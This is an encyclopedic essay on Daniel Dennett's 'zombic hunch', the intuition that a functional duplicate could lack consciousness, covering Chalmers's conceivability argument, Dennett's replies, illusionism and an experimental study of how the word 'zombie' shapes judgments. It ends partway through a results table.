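# Dennett's Zombic Hunch: The Intuition That a Functional Duplicate Could Lack Consciousness

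## What the zombic hunch is

The zombic hunch is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for the common intuition that a being could match a conscious person in everything it does, down to the workings of its brain, and still feel nothing. Dennett introduced the name in a 1999 lecture. He admitted to having the intuition himself but argued that nobody should trust it. One of the best-known arguments against physicalism (the view that everything, including the mind, is physical) starts from the same intuition.

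Suppose a woman stops in a museum in front of a still life by Georges Braque. She looks at the browns and greys, tries to make out the violin, remembers a poster in a friend's kitchen and walks on. Now suppose a duplicate of her stops at the same picture. Its eyes move over the same parts of the canvas, the light causes the same activity in its brain, and that activity brings back the same memory of the kitchen. When asked about the painting, the duplicate says the browns are lovely. But it has no experience of brown, or of anything else. To many people this story seems coherent, and the woman seems to have something the duplicate lacks.

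Philosophers call what the duplicate is missing phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience as the subject feels it. In 1974 Thomas Nagel made "what it is like" to be in a state the standard phrase for this. There is something it is like to see brown or to have a toothache, but presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat that registers twenty degrees. The adjective "phenomenal" distinguishes this sense of "conscious" from others, such as being awake, or paying attention and being able to report what is going on in one's own head. The duplicate is conscious in all those other senses. A being that is conscious in those senses but has no experience is a philosophical zombie. Robert Kirk brought the word into the debate in 1974, four years after Keith Campbell had described much the same creature as an "imitation man".

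The intuition conflicts with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a person wince, complain and want it to stop. In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett (2005) glossed functionalism as the idea that "matter matters only because of what matter can do", and compared the mind with the heart. A heart is a pump, and it could be made of any material that pumps well enough and doesn't harm the blood. Similarly, a mind might be a control system that happens to run on neurons. If functionalism is the whole truth about experience, the museum story is confused, because the duplicate does everything the woman does and therefore has whatever experiences she has.

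### Where the label comes from

Dennett coined the term in his Millennial Lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy. The lecture appeared as *The Zombic Hunch* (2001) in a volume of the Institute's lectures, *Philosophy at the new millennium* (2001). The volume's contents page misprints the title as "The Zombie Hunch". The lecture later became the first chapter of *Sweet Dreams*.

Dennett wanted a new label because critics of mechanistic theories of consciousness, which explain the mind by the joint working of mindless parts, were sure that such theories leave something out but had trouble saying what. Some said qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of brown. Others said feelings, emotions, "what-it's-likeness", or what John Searle called ontological subjectivity. As Dennett told the story, each proposal met serious objections, and many critics gave up the proposals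 but kept the intuition behind them. He defined the zombic hunch as the conviction that remained, that "there is a real difference between a conscious person and a perfect zombie". He called the thesis it leads to zombism, which holds that the "fundamental flaw in any mechanistic theory of consciousness" is its failure to "account for this important difference".

Having the hunch, trusting it and holding the thesis are different things, though easily confused. Having the hunch is a fact about a person's psychology, and Dennett had it: "I can feel the tug as well as anybody". In a draft from the same period, he presented Alan Turing's proposal to replace questions about a machine's inner life with questions about what the machine can do, then told his readers that if they now felt "a sense that your pocket had just been picked", they knew the feeling too. The passage ends with "I feel it,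 but I don't credit it", and it survives in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*, a line-by-line commentary by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

Crediting the hunch means treating the feeling as evidence about consciousness. Dennett refused to do this because he considered the feeling a persistent cognitive illusion. Zombists go further than crediting the hunch and reject a whole class of scientific theories. A person could count the hunch as one weak consideration among many without being a zombist.

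Dennett named four philosophers who, by 1999, had not only felt the hunch but credited it. He said that there were many more, and called them all zombists, "however reluctantly". Searle is known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment against the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. David Chalmers separated the "Hard Problem" of experience from the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does. Colin McGinn holds that humans are not equipped to understand how consciousness arises. Joseph Levine introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" for the distance between physical accounts and felt experience.

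The label fits some of Dennett's opponents badly. Nagel thought that naturalism had so far failed to explain the mind, but he also wrote, in a passage Dennett quoted with approval, that the apparent conceivability of an unconscious but normally functioning human organism is an illusion. Harnad, whom Dennett placed on the same team as Chalmers, protested that he had never thought zombies possible. He was willing to grant that any creature with a frog's full capacities must feel a shock to its foot, as a frog does, but he complained that nobody had explained how or why. This is close to the zombist objection to mechanistic theories, but it doesn't assume that zombies are possible, so refuting the hunch would not answer Harnad's question.

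### What counts as a zombie

The debate depends on how closely the duplicate matches a person. *The Zombic Hunch and the Limits of Thought Experiments* (2006) compares the philosopher's zombie with the slow-walking cannibal corpses of George Romero's film *Dawn of the Dead* (1978), which are easy to tell from living people. A being that merely behaves like a person is closer, but still not close enough. Dennett's earlier definition, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), required only that behavior. Galen Strawson quoted it against him in The New York Review of Books in 2018, observing that a brilliant machine with a flesh-like covering would qualify. Strawson compared such a machine to Arnold Schwarzenegger's character in *The Terminator*, which feels no pain when it loses an arm. An X-ray, however, would be enough to distinguish the Terminator from a human.

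In the lecture Dennett closed this loophole. A zombie is by definition indistinguishable from a conscious being in every test that "third-person" science can devise, meaning every test that an outside observer can carry out. These include conversation, psychological measurements of reaction times and perceptual thresholds, and neurophysiological tests of the brain itself.

Dennett used the cover of *Sweet Dreams* to help readers check whether they had understood this. It carries a Saul Steinberg drawing of a man whose thoughts about Braque and much else fill a huge balloon above his head. The drawing is an equally good picture of a conscious man and of a zombie. A zombie needs the same associations and the same use of memory, since without them only a miracle could make it behave like a conscious person. Chalmers agrees. He says that zombies have a stream of unconsciousness where ordinary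 people have a stream of consciousness, and that whatever explains the flow of information in one explains it in the other. Dennett said that anyone who finds this surprising has been imagining something other than a zombie.

Dennett found that scientists often misunderstood the comparison between zombies and people. Some thought it was about emotional state, or about an imbalance of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how groups of neurons respond). A laboratory could detect those differences, but not the one in the zombic hunch. Many scientists, he reported, were too charitable to believe that philosophers could be arguing about a difference that no laboratory could detect.

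### Physical and functional duplicates

A physical duplicate matches the original particle for particle. A functional duplicate has parts that play the same causal roles as the original's, whatever they are made of, so a device with a silicon component for every neuron might be one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses "duplicate" only for copies that share the brain's physical constitution, and says that a system with the same organization in another material "realizes" that organization. On this usage, a computer simulation of a brain is not a duplicate of the brain, just as simulated water is not a duplicate of water. Whether the simulation realizes the brain's organization depends on what physically happens in the computer.

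A functional duplicate has to copy only the details of the brain that affect how it functions. Dennett illustrated this with ice cream. Psychologists do not record whether their subjects had vanilla or strawberry, because they assume that both flavours simply give the brain energy. If the flavour turned out to make a subtle psychological difference, functionalists would have to include it. Neuromodulators did turn out to make such a difference. A silicon copy that reproduced a brain's wiring but not the effects of its chemistry would therefore not be a functional duplicate by Dennett's standard, and if it lacked experience, that would not count against his view.

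Every physical duplicate is also a functional duplicate, because the same particles under the same physical laws will interact in the same ways, but a functional duplicate can be made of different material. Someone can therefore believe that a silicon copy of a person would feel nothing while denying that this could be true of an atom-for-atom copy. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) takes this position on the basis of idealism, the doctrine that consciousness is the fundamental reality. It argues that an artificial system could be a perfect functional mimic with no inner life because it lacks the self-maintaining boundary of a living thing. On this account, no human being could be a zombie. A functionalist has to reject the possibility of both physical and functional duplicates that lack consciousness.

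If Dennett's perfect zombie must pass neurophysiological tests, it has to be a physical duplicate of a conscious person or something no instrument could distinguish from one. A biopsy would reveal a silicon brain. But the theories Dennett was defending describe only what the parts of a brain do, so a silicon zombie would refute them just as a biological one would.

### Two senses of "could"

The claim that a duplicate could lack experience has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, such a being could exist in our world, under the actual laws of nature. Philosophers call this natural or nomological possibility. The weak reading requires only metaphysical possibility, meaning that such a being could exist in some possible world, perhaps one with different laws. One way to picture this is to imagine God fixing the position and behaviour of every particle in the universe. If he then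 had to do something more to make people feel pain, he could have stopped before doing it, and the result would have been a zombie world, physically identical to ours but without any experience.

Hardly anyone defends the strong reading for physical duplicates, and the debate is about the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually assume that none of us is a zombie and that zombies cannot exist in our world. It adds that zombies must obey the causal closure of the physical, the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes. If zombies' movements had no physical explanation, physicalists would have no reason to worry about them.

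Chalmers accepts the weak reading and rejects the strong one. He thinks a zombie world is metaphysically possible. Yet Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that functional organization fully determines conscious experience, using thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. He called the result "a sort of nonreductive functionalism". It is functionalist because anything in our world with the right organization has the corresponding experience, and nonreductive because this connection depends on a law of nature that might have been different. As the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is consistent with worlds that have other laws, where functionally identical systems differ in experience or some have none.

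Chalmers therefore expects the duplicate in the museum to enjoy the browns exactly as the woman does. He and Dennett would both predict that any actual machine or person with the right organization is conscious. Dennett reported that Chalmers considers zombies impossible "in every realistic sense", but still listed him among those who credit the hunch. So someone can credit the hunch without suspecting that any actual person is a zombie.

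### The conceivability argument

Chalmers argues that the mere possibility of a zombie is enough to refute physicalism, so the disagreement matters even if it makes no difference to what anyone should expect to meet. *Describing zombies* reproduces what he called the basic argument, from his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Its premises are that our world contains conscious experiences and that a world physically identical to ours, in which the facts about consciousness do not hold, is logically possible. It concludes that those facts are something over and above the physical facts, and that materialism (for present purposes, physicalism) is therefore false.

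The argument depends on the claim about the other world, which Chalmers defends by appealing to what we can conceive. In the full argument, P is the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about our world, and Q is some truth about experience, such as that somebody is seeing brown.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
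4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The argument is valid, so a physicalist has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is close to a definition. If physicalism is true, the physical facts settle all the others, and a world with the same physical facts and different experiences would show that they do not. (A full zombie is more than the argument needs. A physical duplicate to whom coffee tasted different would do as well.)

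Premise 2 is more contentious, because people can apparently conceive of impossible things. For example, it seems conceivable that water could have turned out not to be H2O, yet water could not have been anything else. Chalmers answers that experience is a special case. We pick out water by its look and behaviour, so we can imagine other stuff that looks and behaves the same and mistake this for imagining water with a different chemistry. But we pick out pain by how it feels, and anything that feels like pain is pain, so we can't make the same mistake about it.

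The zombic hunch enters at premise 1. A scenario is "conceivable" in this sense if ideal reflection would reveal no contradiction in its description, which is a stricter test than being able to picture it. Chalmers reports that the zombie story "certainly seems" coherent to him and that he can find no contradiction in it. This impression is the hunch, or very close to it. He also argues that a contradiction would require a conceptual link between physical terms and terms for experience, and that no such link exists. But it is hard to see how anyone could show this except by looking for a link and failing to find one, and a reader who does not already share the intuition may feel that the search has barely begun.

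In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers described a choice between revising our conception of consciousness and revising our conception of nature. He chose to revise our conception of nature by adding laws for experience to the laws of physics. Dennett rejected this. He said that philosophers who think they have conceived of a zombie are badly mistaken about what they have done.

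## Dennett's arguments against relying on the intuition

In the lecture, Dennett said that anyone who credits the hunch needs a good argument for it, and that he had found no good ones and plenty of bad ones. Much of his own case therefore challenges the reasons people have for trusting the hunch. He returned to an old image that makes mechanical explanations of the mind look hopeless, and asked what his opponents' alternatives would explain. He also accused people of failing to imagine zombies properly, and rejected a demand that Chalmers makes of theories of consciousness. These arguments don't prove that zombies are impossible, but if they succeed, they leave the hunch without independent support.

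### Leibniz's mill

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing other parts, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that we must look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, not in a machine.

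It doesn't help to reply that the brain's workings are too small to inspect. Leibniz reasoned in a 1710 passage, which Dennett quoted in a footnote, that if nobody can conceive how perception arises in a coarse machine, nobody can conceive how it arises in a fine one. With sharper senses, we would see the fine machine just as we now see the coarse one.

Dennett called Leibniz's mill argument a non sequitur because it draws a conclusion about what a machine can be from premises about what a visitor can see and understand. At most, the premises support the claim that nobody will ever understand how machinery produces perception, and machinery might still produce it. Someone could even use the mill to illustrate the opposite view, that consciousness is the product of a mechanism too complicated for us to follow, though the mill wouldn't prove that either. Dennett classed the mill as an "intuition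 pump", his term for a thought experiment that works by provoking an intuition.

He also suggested that the visitor sees nothing because the visitor is standing too close. Someone who walked into a chess computer enlarged in the same way would see switches opening and closing, and none of them would look like a plan to trap the queen. The plan is there, but the visitor would have to look at the software instead of the switches to find it. Dennett thought computers had ended the appeal of Leibniz's image, because their abilities make sense at a high level of description even though they are almost invisible at a low one.

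This works for chess because playing chess is something a machine does. Chalmers denies that feeling is like that. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), he insisted that facts of the form "I can't imagine" play no role in his arguments. He argued that physical theories describe structures and how they change, and that such descriptions only ever add up to more structure and function. He compared consciousness with sensorimotor integration, the brain's use of information from several senses to control movement. Scientists know little about how this works, but they know they will have explained it once they find the mechanism that brings the information together and show how it operates. Chalmers argued that they could do the same for experience and still not know why the mechanism's operation comes with any feeling. On this view, describing the software instead of the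 gears would not help, because the software level contains only more functions.

Dennett had already attacked this distinction in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), where he claimed that the functions of consciousness are the very thing that makes people wonder how a brain could have it. He listed what impressed him about his own consciousness, including his delights and dismays, his inability to hold more than a few things in mind, and his tears at the memory of a loved one's death. He said that all of these are functions or dispositions to perform functions, and that subtracting them leaves nothing except, in some people, a "weird conviction" that something is left over.

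Chalmers replied that the list leaves out the most obvious items, such as the visual field and the way emotions feel. He added an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Without its hue, a colour is perhaps no longer worth calling a colour, but colours also have brightness and saturation, so it doesn't follow that a colour is only its hue. Similarly, experience might require function and still be more than function.

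Dennett was right about Leibniz's mill. Picturing gears or neurons and feeling that they could not contain perception is no evidence about whether they do. But Chalmers's argument does not depend on the mill. The criticism also weakens McGinn's position less than Dennett suggested. McGinn holds that explaining consciousness is beyond human powers, which is close to the modest conclusion that Dennett accepted the mill could illustrate.

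### Thinking about Braque

Several of Dennett's opponents hoped that physics could explain consciousness, since mechanistic explanations seemed to fail. Chalmers proposed treating experience as a fundamental feature of the world, alongside mass and charge. Strawson thought the mystery came from a mistaken picture of matter. The physicist Roger Penrose speculated about quantum fluctuations in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons.

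Dennett answers that, as far as anyone knows, a neuron and a yeast cell obey the same physics and differ only in anatomy. If the new physics explains consciousness by the way tiny parts act on one another, the visitor to Leibniz's mill could shrink and be just as baffled inside a microtubule. If instead each neuron has a speck of consciousness simply because of what it is made of, no neuron has any knowledge of art, dogs or mountains, and it remains unexplained how neurons make up somebody who thinks about Braque, poodles and Kilimanjaro.

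Dennett called this the "topic-of-consciousness question". Supposing that the cells are conscious does not answer it, because a conscious cell would know no more about Braque than an unconscious one. Only a theory of how the parts work together could answer it, and we already have such theories for simpler systems. A chess computer wins games although its parts know nothing about chess, and an autopilot whose parts know nothing about the sea steers a straighter course than an experienced sailor. Dennett doubted that exotic physics would add much once we had a theory of this kind for consciousness.

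This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that conscious matter could replace a theory of information processing, but Chalmers does not think that. He allows that most of a theory of human consciousness may be about physical processing, and Dennett acknowledged that Chalmers would count the topic question among the "easy" problems. Chalmers took much the same view of intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, in *The Conscious Mind*. He thought that philosophers should be able to analyse it in terms of causal connections to behaviour and the environment, leaving aside anything that felt experience may add to it.

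In that sense the duplicate in the museum also thinks about Braque, and for the same reasons as the woman. An explanation of how her cells do this therefore can't explain what she has and the duplicate lacks, so even a complete answer to the topic question would not count against the hunch. At most, it would narrow what Dennett has to explain away, since the duplicate shares the woman's subject matter, memories and associations, and lacks only the look of the brown. Dennett expected the same treatment to eliminate that difference too, but the topic question gives no reason to expect this.

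### Zombies and zimbos

Dennett (1995) argued in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that philosophers who claim to conceive of a zombie have not done so. By definition, a zombie does and says everything that a person does. These philosophers, he wrote, always underestimate the task of imagining one and picture something that falls short of the definition. The apparent coherence of what they picture is therefore not evidence that zombies are coherent.

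Dennett's evidence was a recent exchange about zombies. Todd Moody had imagined Zombie Earth, a planet whose people behave much as we do but have no experience. He argued that they would never invent words such as "dream" or "see", and that the lack of these words would reveal that they were zombies. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), Flanagan and Polger described how zombies could invent the words. Zombies sometimes bump into trees, so they start warning one another to turn round, and they come to call having their light sensors pointed the right way "seeing". Their speech centres stay active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they report the resulting stories and call them "dreams". Flanagan and Polger still thought it "highly unlikely", though possible, that Moody's zombies would develop such a vocabulary.

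Dennett objected to the word "unlikely", arguing that if zombies behave as we do, they are exactly as likely as we are to start talking about minds. This must be right for physical duplicates, because whatever led our ancestors to talk about dreams happened in their brains and throats, and the same things happened in the duplicates. It is less clear for beings that merely behave like us, since a different mechanism might be capable of such talk but much less likely to start it unprompted. Moody's description allows either kind. But the conceivability argument needs physical duplicates, and even two philosophers who were correcting someone else's picture of zombies had let their own fall short of that standard.

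To help readers notice when they make this mistake, Dennett brought back the zimbo from *Consciousness Explained*. A zimbo is a zombie that has informational states about its own states. Suppose a luna moth has no experience. It detects a chemical in the air and flies off to mate without reflecting on any of this. A zimbo that detects a signal can also register that it has detected it, remember the last time, and wonder whether to act. Any zombie that could pass for a person would have to be a zimbo, because an examiner could ask it what answering the previous question was like. Zimbos therefore think that they are conscious and that their pains hurt, or are at least in the zombie equivalent of that state.

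Dennett used zimbos to give an account of pain. In a simple animal, a damage sensor can trigger withdrawal directly. In humans, other processes can override the alarm, and the struggle leaves traces such as complaints, a wish for revenge, and memories of how awful it was. Flanagan and Polger had said that zombies are only "informationally sensitive", whereas people are also "experientially sensitive". Dennett replied that they had put the distinction in the wrong place. He had tried out on his students the tempting idea that zombies would pull their hands off a hot stove but would not be upset by memories of the pain. This is false of zimbos, though it might be true of simple zombies. He advised anyone who proposes a difference between people and zombies to check that it is not merely a difference between zimbos and simpler zombies.

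This leaves the believer in zombies with two options. One is to admit that zimbos are conscious, in which case a zombie that passes for a person is a contradiction. The other is to say that consciousness is something else, but Dennett complained that it then has no connection with anything familiar. He compared the second option to the mistake of treating health as an extra part that one could remove while leaving all the bodily powers in place. Someone who made this mistake might claim that a thing without health could in principle pole-vault, swim the English Channel and climb Mount Everest, and then wonder what health is for. Dennett thought that consciousness, like health, is not a removable part of this kind.

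Chalmers takes the second option. He gives his zombie sophisticated perception, categorization, access to information and powers of report, and finds that the story "remains as coherent as ever". He accepts that people can misdescribe what they imagine. Someone who pictures leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem might think they have imagined the theorem being false, when they have really imagined the mathematicians making a mistake. But he holds that a critic must say where the contradiction in the zombie story lies. It isn't enough to object that nobody can picture billions of neurons, because the neurons would matter only through the capacities they provide, and he has already included those.

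Dennett could not show where the contradiction in the idea of a zombie was. He wrote that he had never seen a defence of zombies that avoided mis-imagining them, and he predicted that the tradition would die overnight if philosophers stopped doing so, but he admitted that he could not prove this. He was generalizing from the defences he had seen, and Chalmers, whom he later praised for exposing bad ways of imagining zombies, is an exception. Dennett is another, since he knew the definition as well as anybody and still felt the tug of the intuition. His comparison with health does not supply the missing proof. Everyone can see that a body with all the powers of a healthy one is healthy, but plenty of people who understand what a zimbo is do not see that it must be conscious.

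Dennett also compared zombies to "epiphenomenal gremlins", imaginary beings that have no effects on anything. The worry is that if zombies can function without consciousness, it must do nothing in us. Polger replied in *Zombies explained* (2000) that this does not follow from the possibility of unconscious functional duplicates. An artificial heart can do a heart's work without muscle, but muscle still does the pumping in a natural heart. This defence is not available for physical duplicates, because they have all the same parts as we do.

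### Nagel's concession

Nagel agreed that zombies are impossible, but for a different reason. Dennett quoted with approval Nagel's remark about an illusion, from *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998), a lecture Nagel gave to the Royal Institute of Philosophy the year before Dennett's. Dennett's quotation stops just before Nagel attributes the illusion to "the limitations of our understanding". Nagel did not accuse anyone of leaving out some of the zombie's mental machinery, and he found "no hidden verbal contradiction" in the description of a zombie. He argued that we think of the body from the outside and the mind from the inside, and that these ways of thinking are so different that we would probably miss a necessary connection between body and mind even if there were one.

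Dennett compared this with the history of sound. Before anyone knew that sounds are waves, the suggestion that a sound has microscopic parts would have made no clear sense. People could easily have mistaken this for proof that sounds have no such parts.

The concession supports Dennett against Chalmers, because it explains how a story could survive careful reflection and still be impossible. It does not support functionalism, which Nagel rejected. He conjectured that pain has a physiological nature as well as a felt quality and a function, so a mechanism built quite differently from us might have a state that does everything pain does without being pain. Nagel's view therefore rules out zombies that are physical duplicates but allows functional duplicates that feel no pain, a possibility Dennett could not accept.

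### Pseudo-kangaroos

Chalmers does not expect to meet a zombie any more than Dennett did. But according to Dennett, Chalmers complained that functionalists' work is incomplete because they cannot supply fundamental laws from which it follows that zombies are impossible. Dennett replied that only someone who already takes the hunch seriously would ask for such laws. It makes sense to want them if there is a fundamental division between things that have consciousness and things that lack it, but they are unnecessary if consciousness is like locomotion or predation, which come in many varieties with different evolutionary histories. Nobody asks for fundamental laws that rule out pseudo-kangaroos, and Dennett thought that kangaroos, though wonderful, were not special enough to need them.

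Chalmers gives his own kangaroo example in *The Conscious Mind*, where he points out that a creature must have the right ancestors to be a kangaroo. So pseudo-kangaroos are possible in one sense. An animal that formed by chance in the outback, matching a kangaroo atom for atom, would not be a kangaroo, because it would have no parents. But we can't imagine a copy of the entire physical world, including the whole history of marsupials, that has no kangaroos in it, because having the right bodies and ancestry is enough to make the animals kangaroos.

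No special law is needed to exclude pseudo-kangaroos from that world, because the physical facts and the meaning of "kangaroo" already exclude them. Chalmers wants laws for experience because he thinks the physical facts and the meaning of "experience" leave open who has it. The comparison will therefore persuade only those who already think the physical facts settle who has experience, just as they settle which animals are kangaroos.

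Dennett's other comparisons have similar problems. He imagined a vitalist who accepts explanations of reproduction, growth and self-repair but says that they leave out life itself, and a "cutist" who wants physics to recognize cuteness as a fundamental property. Chalmers answered that real vitalists doubted whether a physical system could perform the functions of life, and never asked why those functions come with life. Once someone has explained how cute things look and behave, only our experience of them as cute is left to explain, and experience was already what the dispute was about.

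But Dennett's complaint holds without the kangaroo example, because if the hunch is the only reason to demand the laws, the demand can't count as further support for the hunch. The same is largely true of zombies. Cottrell explains that philosophers use them because it is hard to tell directly whether an account of the brain's functions leaves anything out. If we have a coherent intuition that it does, we should be able to conceive of a zombie. Conceiving of one then makes the intuition more vivid but adds no evidence for it.

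Chalmers has other arguments, including Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but not what it is like to see red. But Chalmers acknowledged that all his arguments take consciousness for granted, in a sense he distinguishes from functions such as discrimination and report, and that Dennett would presumably dispute this starting point.

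### The burden of proof

Dennett challenged defenders of zombies to show how conscious beings differ from them without underestimating the zombies. He promised to "apologize handsomely" if anyone could show him why the idea deserved to be taken seriously. He accused Chalmers of arguing in a circle, quoting John Roberts's complaint that the only evidence for experience as a fundamental phenomenon is a belief in it. Chalmers replied that he had not postulated experience to explain something else, since experience is itself one of the things that need explaining.

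Chalmers thought the burden of proof lay with Dennett. He reported that in informal surveys, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught, a large majority said that something more than functions needs explaining. He also noted that Dennett had often called his own position radical and counterintuitive. Chalmers held that denying something so widely accepted requires a strong argument. He found about a paragraph of argument in Dennett's 1996 paper, the list of delights, dismays and tears, and said that treating everything on the list as a function assumed the point at issue.

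The charge is only partly fair. Dennett's criticisms of Leibniz and of the demand for laws do not presuppose functionalism, and someone who believed in souls could accept both. The first half of the zimbo argument, which shows that people underrate zombies, relies only on the definition. But he then suggested that explaining zimbos' talents answers all the real questions about consciousness, which follows only if those talents are all that needs explaining. Dennett seems to have realized this, since he called the suggestion a plea.

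Williams and Barwich, in *Science as Intuition Pump*, defend Dennett against the charge that he begs the question in favour of naturalism, which they consider a common misreading of his work. Mandik and Weisberg offer materialists a more general defence, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that any concept is open to revision and that we should believe in whatever our best overall theory requires. On this approach, we keep or drop the conviction that experience is more than function, like any other, depending on how well the theory as a whole does.

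A survey also cannot settle who has the burden of proof. The popularity of the hunch counts in its favour only if people would be less likely to have it if it were false. Dennett thought people would have it whether or not it was true, and to support this claim he needed to explain where the hunch comes from.

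## Whether the intuition is a cognitive illusion

In his lecture *The Zombic Hunch: Extinction of an Intuition?*, Dennett predicted that the intuition would survive even after people had a good theory of consciousness. He thought a mechanistic theory would still seem to leave something out, but people would know that it didn't and would stop treating the hunch as a reason to reject it. Similarly, the Sun still seems to circle the Earth, but nobody counts this against astronomy. Living things still seem to contain an extra spark that stones lack, though biologists explain life without one.

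Harnad accepted what Dennett said about the Sun and about life, but denied that consciousness is similar. People gave up the old beliefs because astronomers and biologists had explained what was actually happening. Nobody has done the same for feeling, and Harnad suspected that nobody could. So Dennett was entitled to say only that we should adjust our beliefs if someone finds the explanation, which Harnad said he was ready to do.

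Astronomy also explains why the Sun seems to move. The Earth turns so smoothly that the sky looks just as it would if the Sun were circling us, so the sky's appearance isn't evidence either way. To establish that the zombic hunch is the same kind of illusion, Dennett needed to show that people would have it even if a mechanistic theory of consciousness left nothing out.

### Seeming to feel

Some of Dennett's critics think consciousness is the one thing nobody can be under an illusion about. In his New York Review essay, Strawson gave the example of a hypnotist who makes you feel intense pain although nothing has injured you. He argued that the pain is still real, because seeming to feel pain is feeling pain. Harnad sided with Descartes, arguing that a person with a toothache may be wrong about the tooth but not about what the toothache feels like. Chalmers also thinks that we know our experience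 directly, without inferring it from anything else.

This objection does not affect the claim that the hunch is an illusion. The hunch is a belief about what a duplicate could lack, and a person can be wrong about that while being right about their own pain. Nagel and Harnad, for example, accept that pain hurts without believing in zombies. But mechanistic theories seem to leave out the way experience feels, so to maintain that they leave out nothing, Dennett had to say what this feeling is.

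Dennett's approach begins with heterophenomenology, a method in which an investigator interprets a subject's words and button presses as expressions of belief, and lists what the subject believes about their own experience. The investigator also records whatever instruments can measure in the brain and body, and does not assume that the beliefs are true. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) admitted that the method can be creepy. If you ran into his laboratory to warn him of a fire, he would write down that you believe the building is on fire and ask what it is like for you to believe that.

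Psychologists have good reasons for this caution. Most people think they see their whole visual field in detail, yet they cannot identify a playing card held out at arm's length to one side. Roger Shepard's subjects said they compared drawings of objects by mentally rotating one of them. Shepard tested this claim by timing their answers, which took longer the further the object had to turn, consistent with a rotation of about 60 degrees a second. Even then, psychologists kept arguing about what the subjects' brains were doing.

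Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not just beliefs about them. Dennett replied that if you have experiences you don't believe you have, they are as inaccessible to you as to everyone else. And if you believe you have experiences that you don't have, the theory needs to explain the belief. This leaves the ordinary case, in which brown looks a certain way to the woman in the museum and she believes it does. Dennett allowed that the best explanation of a belief is often that it is true. Harnad complained at almost every step of his commentary that he had asked for an explanation of feelings and received one of beliefs about feelings.

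Dennett and Chalmers debated the method of heterophenomenology in 2001. Dennett challenged Chalmers to name a worthwhile experiment that it would forbid. Chalmers later acknowledged that they could accept the same experiments, but he thought they differed over how to interpret the results. Chalmers treats a subject's report as a guide to their experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, while Dennett treats it only as something to explain.

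In masked priming, an experimenter flashes the word "scared" and covers it so quickly that people sincerely deny having seen it, but they become more likely to complete "fri" as "fright" than as "frigid". They may have experienced the word and immediately forgotten it, or never experienced it. Chalmers thought that on Dennett's view this question had little content. Dennett answered that scientists might settle it with a theory that had succeeded elsewhere, but that the subjects could not settle it by introspection. If so, people do not always know what they have experienced. A critic can still insist that nobody is wrong about a pain while feeling it.

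Heterophenomenology cannot settle the dispute between Dennett and his opponents, because it would produce the same catalogue for the woman in the museum and her zombie duplicate. His opponents conclude that the catalogue omits what matters. Dennett presented the method as neutral, so he also needed a theory to support the claim that the catalogue omits nothing.

Illusionism holds that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers describe it, seems to exist but does not. In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish does not believe in the special inner feel that a zombie would lack, and he accepts that in one sense this makes us all zombies. He complains that this leads some readers, including Strawson, to suppose he denies that people have feelings or can suffer. Illusionists accept that people have pains, but deny that those pains have a private inner quality over and above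 everything that pain does, even though people take them to have one.

Illusionists answer Strawson by distinguishing two meanings of "seems". An experience can seem a certain way because it feels that way, or because the person is disposed to judge that it does. Illusionists need only the second meaning. They say that the brain represents its own states as having a special quality, and that the representation doesn't need to have that quality, just as a drawing of a dragon doesn't need to breathe fire. Strawson would reply that someone in agony has much more than a disposition to judge. Illusionists would take this reply as another expression of the judgement that needs explaining. Both sides expect introspection to favour Strawson, so it can't settle the dispute.

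### Calling the copy a zombie

If the hunch is an illusion, the word "zombie" may help produce it, as Fischer and Sytsma (2021) suspected in *Zombie Intuitions*. In a random sample of American English, more than 80% of the word's uses referred to the film monster. When a word has one dominant meaning, readers find it hard to suppress its associations even when the context rules them out. Philosophers tell readers to set aside the rotting flesh but keep the lack of experience, and Fischer and Sytsma thought that associations with the film monster then make the lack of experience easier to accept.

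The researchers asked people with little or no training in philosophy to imagine that scientists scan a person and build a copy, molecule by molecule. The copy has the same body and brain and behaves the same way, but "all is dark inside". The story called the copy a "zombie" for one group and a "duplicate" for the other. Both groups rated statements about the copy from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Of 638 eligible participants, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks.

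Participants who read about a duplicate clearly tended to agree that it would be conscious, while those who read about a zombie were neutral on average. The difference was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), a medium-sized effect. The zombie group was also more willing to attribute typical features of film zombies to the copy, such as slow movement and a lifeless face, even though the story had ruled these out.

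Averages do not reveal how many people imagined a true philosophical zombie. To do that, a participant had to accept that the copy matched the original in body and behaviour, and also deny that it was conscious. Among the 188 participants who accepted the match, these were the shares who rejected each statement about consciousness:

| Statement rejected | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
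|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
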